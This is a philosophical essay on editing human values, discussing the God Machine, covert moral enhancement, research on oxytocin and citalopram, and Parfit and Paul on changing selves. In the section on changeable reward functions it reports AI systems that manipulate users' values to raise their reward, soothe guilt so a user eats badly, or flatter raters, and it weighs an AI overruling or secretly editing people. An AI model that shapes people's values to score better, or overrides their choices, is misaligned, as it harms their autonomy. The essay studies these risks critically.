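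The machine isn't a moral enhancement in their sense, because it leaves people's motives as they were. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend it partly with an argument from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. If a device in a woman's brain would make her do the right thing whenever she was about to choose wrongly, but she always chooses rightly for good reasons, the device never operates. She deserves as much credit as anyone else, even though she couldn't have chosen otherwise. Similarly, a man who decides to stay in a room stays freely, even if someone has secretly locked the door.

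Persson and Savulescu add that the machine restricts very little. Laws already forbid murder, and people who live under decent laws aren't slaves. The machine goes further by making murder impossible, whereas people can break a law and accept the punishment. They think the horror of the crimes justifies this, because a torturer's freedom matters very little compared with what he does to his victim.

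Harris draws his objection from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made mankind "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris thinks there is no virtue in doing right without the freedom to do wrong. He believes he would not want to give up that freedom even to survive, though he admits he might lack the courage when the time came. He also thinks the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from small wrongs such as tax evasion. They quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who asks why anyone should gain knowledge of good and evil if that requires the torture of a child.

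The locked room is a good answer to Harris only if the man doesn't know about the lock, but people would know about the God Machine. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* (Young, 2020) argues that they could then no longer praise themselves or others for refraining from grave crimes. That seems a small loss, since few people take much pride in refraining from such crimes. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (Pugh, 2017) makes a similar point against Harris, who still has to explain why people's freedom to do wrong matters more than their doing right.

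This is very hard to explain for murder but much easier for value editing, because most edits wrong nobody. The machine's rule allows it to interfere only to prevent something worse than interference, so it would let the four have their operation and the woman who hates her envy have hers.

### Acts, intentions and character

Suppose a man asks a clinic to remove his reluctance to kill. An AI trying to prevent murder could intervene at three points. It could refuse him the operation, blocking the change to his character. It could allow the operation but change his mind if he ever decided to kill someone, as the God Machine would. Or it could wait until he tried to poison someone and then make the poison harmless, as Yudkowsky's Sysop would.

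Refusing the operation restricts the most people. If a thousand people want it and only one would go on to attempt a murder, the AI refuses all thousand to stop that one. The other two methods interfere only with the would-be murderer, but they require the AI to watch everybody. Refusal has the advantage of being open, so the man knows that the AI has refused him and can argue, appeal or campaign for a different rule.

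Blocking his intention leaves him knowing less about himself than any other method would. He may hate his brother for thirty years, decide every spring to kill him, and forget each time. He never learns that he needs help, and his brother has no warning to keep away. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) asks whether anything deserves to be called moral enhancement if it denies people the chance to choose to try to be good. A man who doesn't know what he keeps deciding can't try to become better. If the poison fails instead, he at least knows what he did. An AI that can reliably stop the act therefore has little reason to alter his intention.

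Stopping the act isn't always enough. Some attacks would be too fast to stop, and the main harm to the guru's follower is the change in her, so the AI would have no later crime to block.

The God Machine's technique could also enforce a ban on value editing. A woman on her way to the clinic would lose interest and walk home believing she had decided against it herself. Locking the clinic would insult her much less, because she would know that someone had overruled her and her opinion of the edit would still be her own.

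### Power that is never used

In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Robert Sparrow argues that the God Machine takes away people's freedom even if it never interferes with them. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as the absence of domination. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could stop him at any time. The God Machine has the same power over everyone, since the methods it uses to prevent a murder could control any other decision.

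If Sparrow is right, Persson and Savulescu measured the wrong thing when they counted how few choices the machine blocks. His conclusion that it removes people's freedom "altogether" is too strong, since people with such a machine can still marry, emigrate or take up the cello, and that matters a great deal to them. But he has identified a difference that the comparison with law leaves out. Police officers also have the power to do more than the law allows, but other people can catch and remove those who do.

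Harris had asked who would review the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could do so regularly, moving borderline kinds of act on or off the forbidden list. But killing or torturing innocent people who haven't consented would always be forbidden, and some other kinds of act would always be allowed. If members of the assembly were about to change any of these fixed rules, the machine would stop them.

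This makes the problem worse, because the machine would be altering the minds of the people whose job is to check it. Suppose its makers had written the permanent list badly, so that the machine treated a doctor who switches off a dying patient's ventilator as a murderer. No assembly could correct the mistake, and its members might not realize they had tried. Constitutions also put some rights beyond the reach of a majority, but legislators who try to remove such a right remember trying.

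Sparrow also applies Habermas's contrast between upbringing and genetic design to moral drugs. A teacher must be able to justify her lessons to a pupil who can answer back, while a person who doses somebody else treats him as an object to adjust, even if the drug and the teaching have the same effect on the brain. Sparrow recounts Persson and Savulescu's argument that drugs needn't threaten freedom any more than a naturally kind temperament does. If people can be free although their choices have causes, a drug can be one of the causes. If freedom requires more, naturally kind people have it anyway, and so could people whose kindness came from a drug. That may be correct about free will, but Sparrow's complaint concerns who holds power over whom. He accepts that people may use drugs to change their own motives, as the woman with her envy would be doing.

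Sparrow also worries about equality. In *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* (2014), he argues that a state running such a programme would have to take sides on what a good character is, and that reliably identifying some people as more moral than others would threaten political equality. In the earlier paper, he imagines someone proposing extra votes for the enhanced. An AI that aggregates values could quietly do the same by giving kinder people's values more weight. This would discount the values of less kind people, and unlike discounting people for having edited themselves, it would appear to respect morality.

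Sparrow expects dictators to use any science of moral enhancement to prove their own superiority, and he doubts that people who can't handle their present weapons could handle such a science. He thinks a society with institutions strong enough to use it safely would probably not need it. An aligned superintelligence would avoid some of these problems because it wouldn't want power for its own sake, but it would still have to decide how much altruism to give up for a given gain in fairness.

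### Enhancement in secret

Most defenders of compulsory enhancement assume people would know about it, but Crutchfield (2019) argues in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* that if it ought to be compulsory, it ought to be secret. He assumes that enhancement is safe, effective and necessary to prevent what Persson and Savulescu call ultimate harm, which means human extinction or a life so bad that it isn't worth living. He argues that a measure against such a threat belongs to public health, so the standards for vaccination and quarantine should apply.

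Crutchfield compares two programmes. In the open one, doctors give children the treatment at a set age and record it. In the secret one, they give it along with ordinary vaccines, tell neither the children nor their parents, and leave it out of the records. He also considers delivering it through the water supply or the ventilation of public buildings. He argues that if people knew about the treatment, some would try to avoid it, and the government would have to fine, exclude or imprison them. The rich could afford the fines. Others would take the treatment and suffer from knowing that they had taken it. Because secrecy would prevent all this, he judges the secret programme better for utility, liberty, equality and fairness. He concedes that the open one is better for transparency and solidarity, and possibly for trust.

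He even thinks secrecy is better for autonomy, because someone who knows that a drug made her generous may find it hard to regard the generosity as her own, but would have no reason to reject it if she didn't know.

These comparisons leave out whether people had a choice. The secret programme needs no punishments only because it gives nobody a chance to refuse. A government that secretly discarded some people's votes would also avoid arrests and hurt feelings, but nobody would say it had protected their liberty. The argument about autonomy has the same fault, because people can feel that a motive is their own without having had any say in acquiring it.

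Crutchfield's conditions for public health measures include public justification. When he applies the conditions, he checks only whether each programme is transparent, and admits that the secret one isn't. But public justification also requires officials to give the people affected reasons they can examine and dispute, which officials can't do for a policy that works only while nobody has heard of it.

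He might reply that voters sometimes approve secret methods in general, as they do with undercover policing, and could allow secret enhancement without learning when it happened. But secrecy would then lose most of its supposed benefits, because everyone would suspect that their values might not be their own, and objectors would start avoiding vaccines and tap water.

In *Covert Moral Bioenhancement, Public Health, and Autonomy* (2019), Zambrano questions whether the public health standards should apply at all, and gives two reasons why an open programme respects autonomy better than a covert one. Crutchfield rejects these criticisms in *It Is Better to Be Ignorant of Our Moral Enhancement* (2019). But he conceded in his original article that a reader who is sure secret enhancement is wrong can use his argument to conclude that compulsory enhancement is wrong too. Vojin Rakić, for example,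 wants enhancement to be voluntary, and regards the loss of free will as a kind of ultimate harm in itself. Crutchfield doubts that the dangerous people would volunteer, which is a fair objection if the aim is to prevent mass murder.

A superintelligence could keep such a programme secret far better than a health department could. This strengthens the objection to secrecy, because people who knew their AI was willing to edit them secretly could no longer treat their satisfaction with it as evidence that it was working for them.

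### What drugs and brain stimulation can do

Secrecy would also hide mistakes, and early research on moral enhancement contained some large ones. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, made people more trusting. Male volunteers inhaled either oxytocin or a placebo and then played a game in which an investor sends money to a stranger, the experimenter triples it, and the stranger decides how much to send back, as *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* (2021) describes. Investors who had inhaled oxytocin sent about 17% more on average.

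Hundreds of studies followed, and many of the effects were small or didn't last. In one, 30 volunteers tried to identify emotions from photographs of people's eyes. They got about 27 of 36 right after oxytocin and 26 after a placebo (*Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, 2022). A later meta-analysis of that test found no effect. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports two attempts to repeat an experiment that measured trust by whether people sealed an envelope containing private information about themselves. Neither found the original effect, which had been one of the strongest in the field. By 2015, six studies had also failed to reproduce Kosfeld's result. In 2020 a much larger replication, co-written by the Kosfeld study's senior author, found no general effect on trust.

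Other experiments suggested that oxytocin might be a poor moral enhancer even if it increased trust, because it might do so only within a person's own group. In 2010 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues ran three experiments in which men made decisions that affected their own money, their group's and a rival group's. Those who had inhaled oxytocin trusted and cooperated with their own group more, and were more willing to act against the rival group in defence. *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder* (2024) cites a meta-analysis which found that oxytocin increased trust within groups but did not change trust towards outsiders. Since later studies failed to replicate oxytocin's effect on trust in general, this pattern needs large replications too.

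A government that had put oxytocin in the air supply in 2006 would have spent years giving people a treatment that probably did nothing, or perhaps made them more loyal to their own group. Scientists discovered the problem because they had published their methods, so other laboratories could repeat the experiments.

The evidence for serotonin is somewhat better. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin activity, and compared it with a placebo and another drug. On citalopram, the volunteers were less likely to approve of directly harming one person to save several, for example by pushing a man in front of a runaway train. They were also less likely to reject unfair offers in a bargaining game.

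Whether this made them more moral depends on one's moral theory, since many philosophers think a person should push the man. Harris and Sarah Chan asked whether Schuringa would have tackled the bomber if he had been more averse to harming people. *Normal Human Variation* (2013) replies that the experiment concerned hypothetical harm to innocent people, and that the passengers who stayed in their seats did so because they were afraid, not because they had a moral objection to stopping a terrorist.

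A later experiment, reported in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015), had 175 healthy adults choose between amounts of money and real electric shocks, which went either to themselves or to a stranger. People on a placebo gave up about 44 pence to spare a stranger one shock and 35 pence to spare themselves one. After a single dose of citalopram, the figures were about 73 and 60 pence. Levodopa, which raises dopamine, removed the difference between what people gave up for a stranger and for themselves.

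Citalopram therefore made people more averse to causing pain, whoever felt it, which isn't quite the same as making them kinder. *How Serotonin Shapes Moral Judgment and Behavior* (2013) discusses the hypothesis that serotonin makes people hold back when they expect something bad to happen. The experiments tested people within hours of one dose, so they don't show whether anybody's values would change over months of treatment.

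Psychedelics may have longer effects. In a 2017 trial, 32 volunteers took psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, and a placebo on different days. On psilocybin they felt more empathy, but their answers to moral dilemmas didn't change. In a trial published in 2025, 29 members of the clergy took psilocybin twice, some immediately and others after a six-month wait. About six months into the trial, those who had taken it reported larger changes in their religious practice and attitudes than those still waiting. But everyone knew who had taken the drug, the changes were self-reported, and people who volunteer for such a trial probably hope to be changed by it.

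Brain stimulation has produced shorter-lived effects. In a 2018 trial with 81 adults, some received 20 minutes of weak electric current to the front of the brain and others a sham treatment. A day later, those who had received the current said they would be less likely than the sham group to commit an assault described in a story. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* (2017) predicts that the technique will shift only some kinds of moral decision rather than make people better in general.

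### Blunt tools and better ones

None of these methods would let the woman remove her envy and keep everything else, or let the four remove their love of wilderness. At best they shift a group's average answer, usually for hours, and sometimes they have unintended effects too. A law against every modification that changes what people care about would therefore prohibit few deliberate edits today, but it might prohibit a good deal of ordinary medicine, since millions of people take citalopram or similar drugs for depression.

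Present tools are a bad guide to what a superintelligence could do. Citalopram acts on serotonin throughout the brain, and serotonin also affects sleep, appetite and mood. Nobody knows how a particular brain stores a particular attachment, so nobody can change one selectively. A superintelligence might find out, and it could alter a person's brain cell by cell or, with an uploaded mind, test each change on a copy first (if the copy agreed). The oxytocin failures show that a nasal spray doesn't control trust, but they are little evidence that nothing could.

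Even with perfect tools, a single change to someone's motives could have both good and bad effects. A man who comes to love his own group more may do more for his neighbours and also be more willing to fight strangers on their behalf. Someone who can't bear to hurt anyone makes a gentle friend but might be unable to help stop a hijacking. A more precise edit could separate some of these effects, for example by making the man more willing to fight only for just causes. But somebody would have to specify which causes are just, and the man's own answer might change after the edit.

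## Whose values judge the change: the earlier or the later self

Someone who edits their motives will judge the result by their new motives, and may approve of something they would once have hated. Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone imagined editing values in a clinic, because ordinary ageing also changes people's values.

### The nobleman's promise

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he changes his mind. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he says. If he loses them, he wants her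 to think that he has ceased to exist, and that the man asking her to revoke the document is only his corrupted later self.

In middle age the Russian does ask his wife to break her promise. Normally he could release her from it, since most people think that anyone of sound mind can waive a promise made to him. Parfit compares him to a general who tells his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The Russian's judgement is sound, unlike that of an addicted smoker who begs for the cigarettes he once told a friend to withhold. His wife can therefore think her promise still binds her only if she believes she made it to a different person, the young man she married, who no longer exists and so cannot release her.

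Parfit thinks this belief can make sense. In an earlier article, Parfit (1973) described the direct psychological connections within a life, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or keeping a character trait. A person may have many or few such connections to his past, and Parfit argues in the book that what he deserves and owes may weaken as they do. For example, a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner may not deserve punishment for injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty.

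Parfit's example gives more support to an AI that holds someone to a restriction she requested herself, perhaps because she expects pressure to edit her values later, than to one that bans editing on its own initiative. An AI might see itself as the wife, protecting people's earlier selves from their later ones, because a large edit could break in an afternoon some of the connections that the Russian lost over decades. But the Russian asked his wife for her promise, and an AI that imposes a ban on its own initiative has made no such promise. A woman who walks into a clinic for an edit also still has her old values, so the AI can't claim to be loyal to her earlier self when it turns her away.

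Even that support is weak. In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) points out that, on Parfit's view, nobody can bind another self by a promise. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young one had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. His wife has presumably changed in twenty years too, so her earlier self's promise may not bind her either. And if losing his ideals really was like dying, she is now his widow and can't give the consent that the document requires from his wife.

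Beck's objection also applies to a possible argument for restriction, that an edit isn't a private matter because it imposes a life on a different person, the later self. If the later self were a different person, an edited man would owe nothing on his old mortgage, and a woman who converted to a new religion would no longer be married to her husband. It seems better to say that one person has had two sets of values. That person's consent can then cover what happens to them later, as it does when someone has a child or emigrates, but they may not know enough to give it.

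### Consenting to what one cannot yet value

L. A. Paul begins *Transformative Experience* (2014) by asking the reader to imagine being offered the chance to become a vampire. The reader's friends have all accepted and say they love it, but say no human could understand why. Their enthusiasm is hard to use as evidence, because they are now vampires judging a choice they made as humans.

An experience can teach people what something is like, as a first taste of durian does, or change what they care about. Paul thinks that having a child often does both, so would-be parents can't rely on the usual way of making a big decision, which is to imagine each possible life and pick the one that seems better. They can't imagine life with a child well enough, and the preferences they would use to judge it may change after the birth. She suggests that they can still choose rationally by asking whether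 they want to discover who they would become.

Patients who consent to knee surgery weigh the risks by values they expect to keep. Someone who consents to a change of values can learn how often the procedure fails, what former patients say and which attachments she will lose, but if Paul is right, she can't learn beforehand what it is like to live by the new values. If informed consent required that knowledge, nobody could consent to parenthood. But it can require her to understand that she lacks the knowledge and that she will later judge her decision by a different standard.

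Someone considering a change to her values could learn some of what she doesn't know about it by trying it for a month. If her old values returned before she decided, she would still judge the change by them, but with better information.

Paul's problem is less severe for some edits than others. The woman who hates her envy has had good days without it and knows quite well what she would be giving up. Someone who has never cared about music knows much less about what loving it would be like.

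In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that people often acquire values by working towards them, and that Paul's account of change as a single leap leaves this out. Someone who gets little from classical music may take a course in it because she suspects there is something in it she can't yet hear. Callard calls such a reason proleptic, meaning that it rests on a partial grasp of a value that the person hopes to grasp fully later. The student regards her present taste as inadequate and looks up to the listener she is trying to become. For Callard, then, the later self can have authority over the earlier one, and the earlier one can recognise that authority.

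This kind of learner effectively consents many times, because she decides whether to go to each class, and by the tenth she understands a little better what she is agreeing to. A clinic that installs a love of music in an hour removes those chances to reconsider. But a man who has worked for years at being patient with his children, and has mostly succeeded, might ask a clinic to complete the change. He has begun to understand what he is asking for, whereas someone who picks a new passion from a menu may have no idea why it is worth having.

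Callard's account explains why the father's new patience would seem more fully his own, but it gives much less reason to forbid the choice from the menu. Some people come to love jazz because they happened to share a flat with a saxophonist, and nobody thinks they needed a proleptic reason first. Gradual effort does not guarantee a good result either, since a recruit to a criminal gang may work hard at becoming ruthless and feel that he understands the appeal of ruthlessness better every month.

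### Ten against nine

A person's earlier and later selves can disagree about whether a change in values is good. Suppose that before an edit to her values, a woman scores her life without it at 10 and her life with it at 2. Afterward, she would score the unmodified life at 1 and the modified life at 9.

| Who does the scoring | Unmodified life | Modified life |
|---|---|---|
| The present self scores both | 10 | 2 |
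| The modified self scores both | 1 | 9 |
| Whoever lives each life scores it | 10 | 9 |

She should refuse the edit by her present standard and have it by the modified one. If each life gets its score from the person living it, refusing wins by 10 to 9. This compromise is fair only if both selves use the same scale. Doubling the modified self's scores to 2 and 18 would not change which life she prefers, but the edit would then win by 18 to 10. There is no agreed way to check whether a contented person's 9 represents as much as an anxious person's 9.

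People who ask for an edit usually favour it by their present values, as the woman who hates her envy does. A woman who really scored the modified life at 2 would rarely go to the clinic. So an AI that checked every request against the person's present values would often repeat a judgement the person had already made. The earlier and later values are more likely to conflict when the change is a side effect, when the person accepts it to keep a job or a marriage, or when somebody else makes it for them.

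In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the standards of the earlier and later selves. He argues that a person should predict outcomes using her present beliefs, but value them using a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. He wrote the book after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. He thinks he should treat himself in such decisions as a collective of selves with different values, much as the AI in the territory treats its ten people.

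If we leave past selves aside, we can give the modified self weight *w* and the present self weight 1 − *w*. The unmodified life then scores 10 − 9*w* and the modified life scores 2 + 7*w*. At equal weights both score 5.5, so the woman should go ahead if the modified self has more than half the weight and refuse if it has less. Averaging therefore can't decide the case until somebody chooses the weights. Weighting selves by how long they last would heavily favour the modified self, since it might last fifty years and the present self only until Tuesday's appointment.

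The sum also counts the score of a modified self who will never exist if the woman refuses. Suppose instead that only the selves who exist in a life may score it. The unmodified life gets 10, and the modified life still gets 2 + 7*w*, which can't exceed 9, so no choice of weights favours the edit. People could reasonably disagree about whether to count a merely possible self's score, and the answer determines whether any weights can favour the edit.

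None of this gives an AI permission to overrule the woman. Pettigrew offers advice to a person making her own choice, and she can decide how much her future self's opinion should matter. An AI could show her the calculation and point out that she has given her future self no weight. If it picked the weights and enforced the answer, it would be making the most personal part of the decision for her. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) observes that theorists have written a lot about what changing values mean for rational choice but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy.

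Later approval is especially weak evidence when someone else causes the change. Defenders of nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any, often say a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects approve of it by their own standards. Pettigrew reports an objection from Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that someone may approve of a nudge only because it led her into an experience that changed her values.

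### When the AI can change the scorer

Carroll and colleagues' work on changeable reward functions, the source of the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, begins with a gentler case. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. So it helps her eat badly without guilt, and she ends up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

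Their model has five parts:

- the possible states of the world;
- the possible states of the person's mind, including anything that affects how she evaluates events;
- the actions open to the AI;
- a rule giving the probability of each next state of the world and of her mind, depending on the current ones and on what the AI does;
- a reward function for every state of mind, which scores what happens.

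The standard model of an AI that learns from rewards has only one reward function, so the best plan is the one with the highest expected total reward. When there are several reward functions, Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no plan is best by all of them. Bob and the woman with two sets of scores are both in such situations.

More mathematics won't remove the ambiguity, because the same numbers can fit a different story in which the AI's influence looks welcome. If Bob hated his first piano lesson and loved all the later ones, few people would mind that the AI had talked him into starting. Somebody has to decide which of his states of mind to trust. The model can only show what follows from each decision, and Carroll and colleagues work through eight of them.

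| Whose scores the AI counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment, as she is then | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | The AI may do anything to her that she ends up endorsing |
| The person at the start | Her old values get locked in, or she ends up in a life she hates |
| The person she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her do better than that, and may still influence her badly |
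| The person at each moment, provided the AI never alters how her values develop | The AI can often do almost nothing |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Quick influence still pays, and the AI is less useful |
| One privileged set of values, such as her CEV | Somebody must choose the set, and pursuing it can still change her |
| Every self she could become, none of whom may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Often only inaction passes |

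Scoring each moment by the person's values at the time becomes more dangerous the further ahead the AI plans. Suppose the woman scores each year of her present life at 10, and the AI could turn her into someone who scores each year at 11. The year of the change scores only 2, because she still judges it by her old values. Over eight years, changing her gives 2 + 7 × 11 = 79, and leaving her alone gives 80. Over ten years the totals are 101 and 100, so the AI changes her. Carroll and colleagues prove that in any simple case with two states of mind and a one-way change, an AI that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to make the change if the changed person's long-run average score is higher.

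Planning only one step ahead isn't a reliable cure. Clickbait briefly gives a reader more pleasure but gradually makes her distrust whatever the system recommends. A system that plans one step ahead always chooses clickbait because it can't take this later distrust into account, which longer planning would allow.

Scoring everything by the final self's values resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter people. Scoring everything by the initial self's values can keep someone doing what he has come to hate. In an example they adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The AI motivates him to become one, and he finds that he hates it. The AI still serves his original ambition, so it keeps him writing, even though he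 now rates every further step at −10.

Under the last definition in the table, the person must expect at least as much from the AI's plan as from the AI doing nothing, whatever state of mind they could reach. If the woman would have her edit without the AI's involvement, stopping her fails this condition, because her modified self would score the unmodified life at 1 instead of 9. If she would otherwise have stayed as she was, editing her also fails, because her present self's score falls from 10 to 2. This cautious rule therefore forbids the AI both to push people into edits and to hold them back. A ban on editing does best when the AI counts only the initial self, by 10 to 2, but that definition also locks people into their old values.

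Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express a person's wishes about her own wishes only indirectly, and suggest that adding such wishes to the model might help it represent autonomy. The addition would help the model describe the woman who hates her envy. She might welcome losing it at a clinic of her choice but be furious to learn that an AI had removed it overnight, though her values the next morning would be the same in both cases.

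*Constructive Alignment* (2026) tries to build on this model. It objects that the cautious rule would often recommend doing nothing, since that satisfies the rule by definition. It proposes that an AI should try to improve people's well-being within limits on how it may change them. Under one limit, the AI measures how much a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values conflict at each moment, and keeps the total over time below a threshold. Another limit caps how dissatisfied she would be at the end, looking back.

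Removing the woman's envy would reduce her inner conflict, because she would stop resenting friends she wants to love. But removing her wish to be free of envy would reduce it too. Both changes would satisfy the limit on later dissatisfaction if she ends up content either way. An AI following these two limits would therefore need another that protects her from manipulation, which the paper also calls for. The coherence it calls for is also within one person, so she could have plenty of it without agreeing with anybody else.

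### Judging how the change came about

If neither self can judge the other fairly, an AI could look at how the values changed instead. Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* takes this approach and tries to explain what makes a change of values legitimate. In one example, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something. He listens attentively for several weeks, goes to more concerts and comes to love jazz. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but because she has joined a cult that venerates it and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members.

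Daniel and Elsa end up with the same harmless taste, so the taste can't explain why Elsa's case is troubling. According to Ammann, the difference is that Daniel directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point, whereas the cult had undermined Elsa's ability to do so. Someone who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommendation system kept showing him videos falls in between.

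Heart surgery is considered legitimate even though the patient can't redirect it halfway through. For a value edit, being able to redirect the process seems less important than choosing it freely and being able to change course afterwards. The woman who has her envy removed easily meets these conditions if the clinic can restore it. The guru's follower does not, because the edit removes her ability to change course. A general ban on editing would also fail because it would prevent legitimate changes, which Ammann counts as a harm in itself.

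The test would forbid pressing a button that instantly turned everyone in the world against war, unless people could somehow back out. Ammann accepts this drawback, but it will frustrate anyone who thinks peace matters more than how people come to want it.

### Asking other people what is wiser

A different test looks at how the new value relates to the old one. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) recruited 500 Americans representative of the country by age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot, about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent who can't get a ten-year-old to do his homework, or the weapons the January 6 rioters used. A chatbot then interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to in answering, and wrote up each person's reply as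 a value.

Next, participants read short stories about a fictional person who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against something it left out. Whenever a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew a link from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links, with only one small loop of circular judgements. When participants saw where their own value was on the graph, 89% thought the placement was fair.

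That is impressive agreement about questions as divisive as abortion. But some of it may reflect persuasive writing, because a language model wrote the stories and was told to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs, of which 100 links can cover at most about 3%. The study also asked people about fictional changes and didn't follow anyone whose values had really changed.

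Participants might well agree that a woman grows wiser if she stops envying her friends' success and starts learning from it. They probably wouldn't say that the four grow wiser by losing their love of wilderness, since becoming indifferent doesn't clarify what was good about that love or balance it against anything. But people are entitled to change without becoming wiser, as they do when they lose interest in chess. An AI could tell the four what most people think of their plan, but if it stopped them for that reason, it would be enforcing the majority's view of a good life.

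An edit could also give someone a wiser value without the learning that is supposed to justify it. She might leave a clinic caring about the right things but be unable to explain what was wrong with her old values. Teaching her first would avoid this problem and let her decide whether she still needed the edit.

### Would she still be the same person?

People seem to regard some values as part of who they are. In the 2008 survey that Sandberg cites, which was part of a set of studies by Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin, students were reluctant to enhance such traits. The researchers also found that an advertising slogan for an enhancing drug could remove this reluctance. People became more interested in fundamental changes when the slogan presented the drug as enabling them to be who they really were.

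In five experiments reported in 2014, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found that people consider moral traits the part of the mind most essential to identity, ahead of memories and well ahead of abilities such as perception. They later surveyed relatives of patients with degenerative brain diseases and found that changes in moral character did more than memory loss to make a patient seem like a different person.

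A clinic should therefore warn a man who wants to become less compassionate that his wife may feel she has lost him, even if he remembers their whole marriage. The slogan result also suggests that people's reluctance is weak protection against good marketing, which is a reason to restrict what clinics may promise.

These studies record people's judgments about identity, which partly reflect what they approve of. The studies don't show that the edited man is literally someone else. Kevin Tobia found in 2015 that people were more inclined to say a man was no longer the same person if an injury had made him cruel than if it had made him kind. An AI that let people make only the changes that left them "the same person" would in effect be judging changes by the public's moral opinions.

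### What consent can settle

Before an edit, only the earlier self can agree to it, and the later self's approval can't replace that agreement. After the edit, any further change, including a reversal, needs the later self's agreement. If the edited woman is content and able to reconsider, an AI that restored her old values against her will would wrong her just as it would have wronged her earlier self by changing her values without consent. In the example with the scores, she may stay at 10 or choose to become someone who scores her life at 9, and the AI wrongs her only if it makes the choice for her.

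She does have to know what she values, and people don't always know. *Moral Change or Noise?* analysed the choices of 404 people who, in at least three sessions over up to two weeks, decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When participants saw the same pair again, they changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. In some cases they may have reconsidered rather than made a mistake.

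Suppose a person's answer to a clinic differs from her settled view 15% of the time, at random. Asking her on three separate days and taking the majority answer would reduce the error rate to about 6%. Requiring three yeses would let through only about 0.3% of people whose settled view was no, but it would turn away 39% of those whose settled view was yes. An AI might require three yeses for irreversible edits and a majority for the rest. The real error rates could be lower, because decisions about one's own mind may be steadier than decisions about imaginary patients.

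Careful questioning also fits Feinberg's view that riskier choices should meet a higher standard of voluntariness. Questioning can't make a choice right by every standard the person will ever hold, but consent doesn't require that. People can marry, emigrate or take holy orders without proving that their future selves will agree.

If the young Russian could have paid a clinic to make his socialism permanent, he wouldn't have needed his wife's promise. A ban on value-changing edits might not cover that operation, because he would care about the same things afterwards, and an AI that wanted to keep humanity's values as they were would favor it. The edit is perfect by his present standard, but he could never again seriously ask whether his ideals were right. An edit that lasted only until the peasants had their land would do everything he wanted and leave him free to become a conservative later.

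## Who could authorise such a rule, 2020 to 2026

The young Russian would probably be making a mistake if he made his socialism permanent, and a superintelligence might be able to show him why. It would still need the right to stop him. Some people think that enough wisdom and kindness would give it that right. Zhou (2026) reports in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* that the blogger Scott Alexander holds that people who had a godlike, benevolent superintelligence should simply ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit, a prospect Zhou finds troubling. Philosophers have had much the same disagreement about wise human rulers.

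### Does knowing better make anyone the boss?

Joseph Raz's account of authority, also in *The Morality of Freedom*, is the most favourable to a wise AI. He calls it the service conception because he thinks authorities exist to serve the people they direct. An official normally has authority over someone if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following the official's directives than by judging for herself. She should then act on the directive instead of weighing it against her own view of the case, as people do when they take a dispute to an arbitrator.

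Suppose a woman is right 80% of the time about whether a brain implant is safe, the AI is right 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right about 96% of the time. She would make fewer mistakes by following the AI, so on Raz's account its safety rules bind her.

Raz thinks authority varies from person to person and from subject to subject. A pharmacologist may not be under the government's authority on drug safety, because she knows more about it than the officials do. This limit would protect hardly anyone from a superintelligence. Raz set out another limit in a 2006 essay that would protect more people, which is that nobody has authority over matters where it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Most people would include marriage among these matters, and what to care about seems at least as personal.

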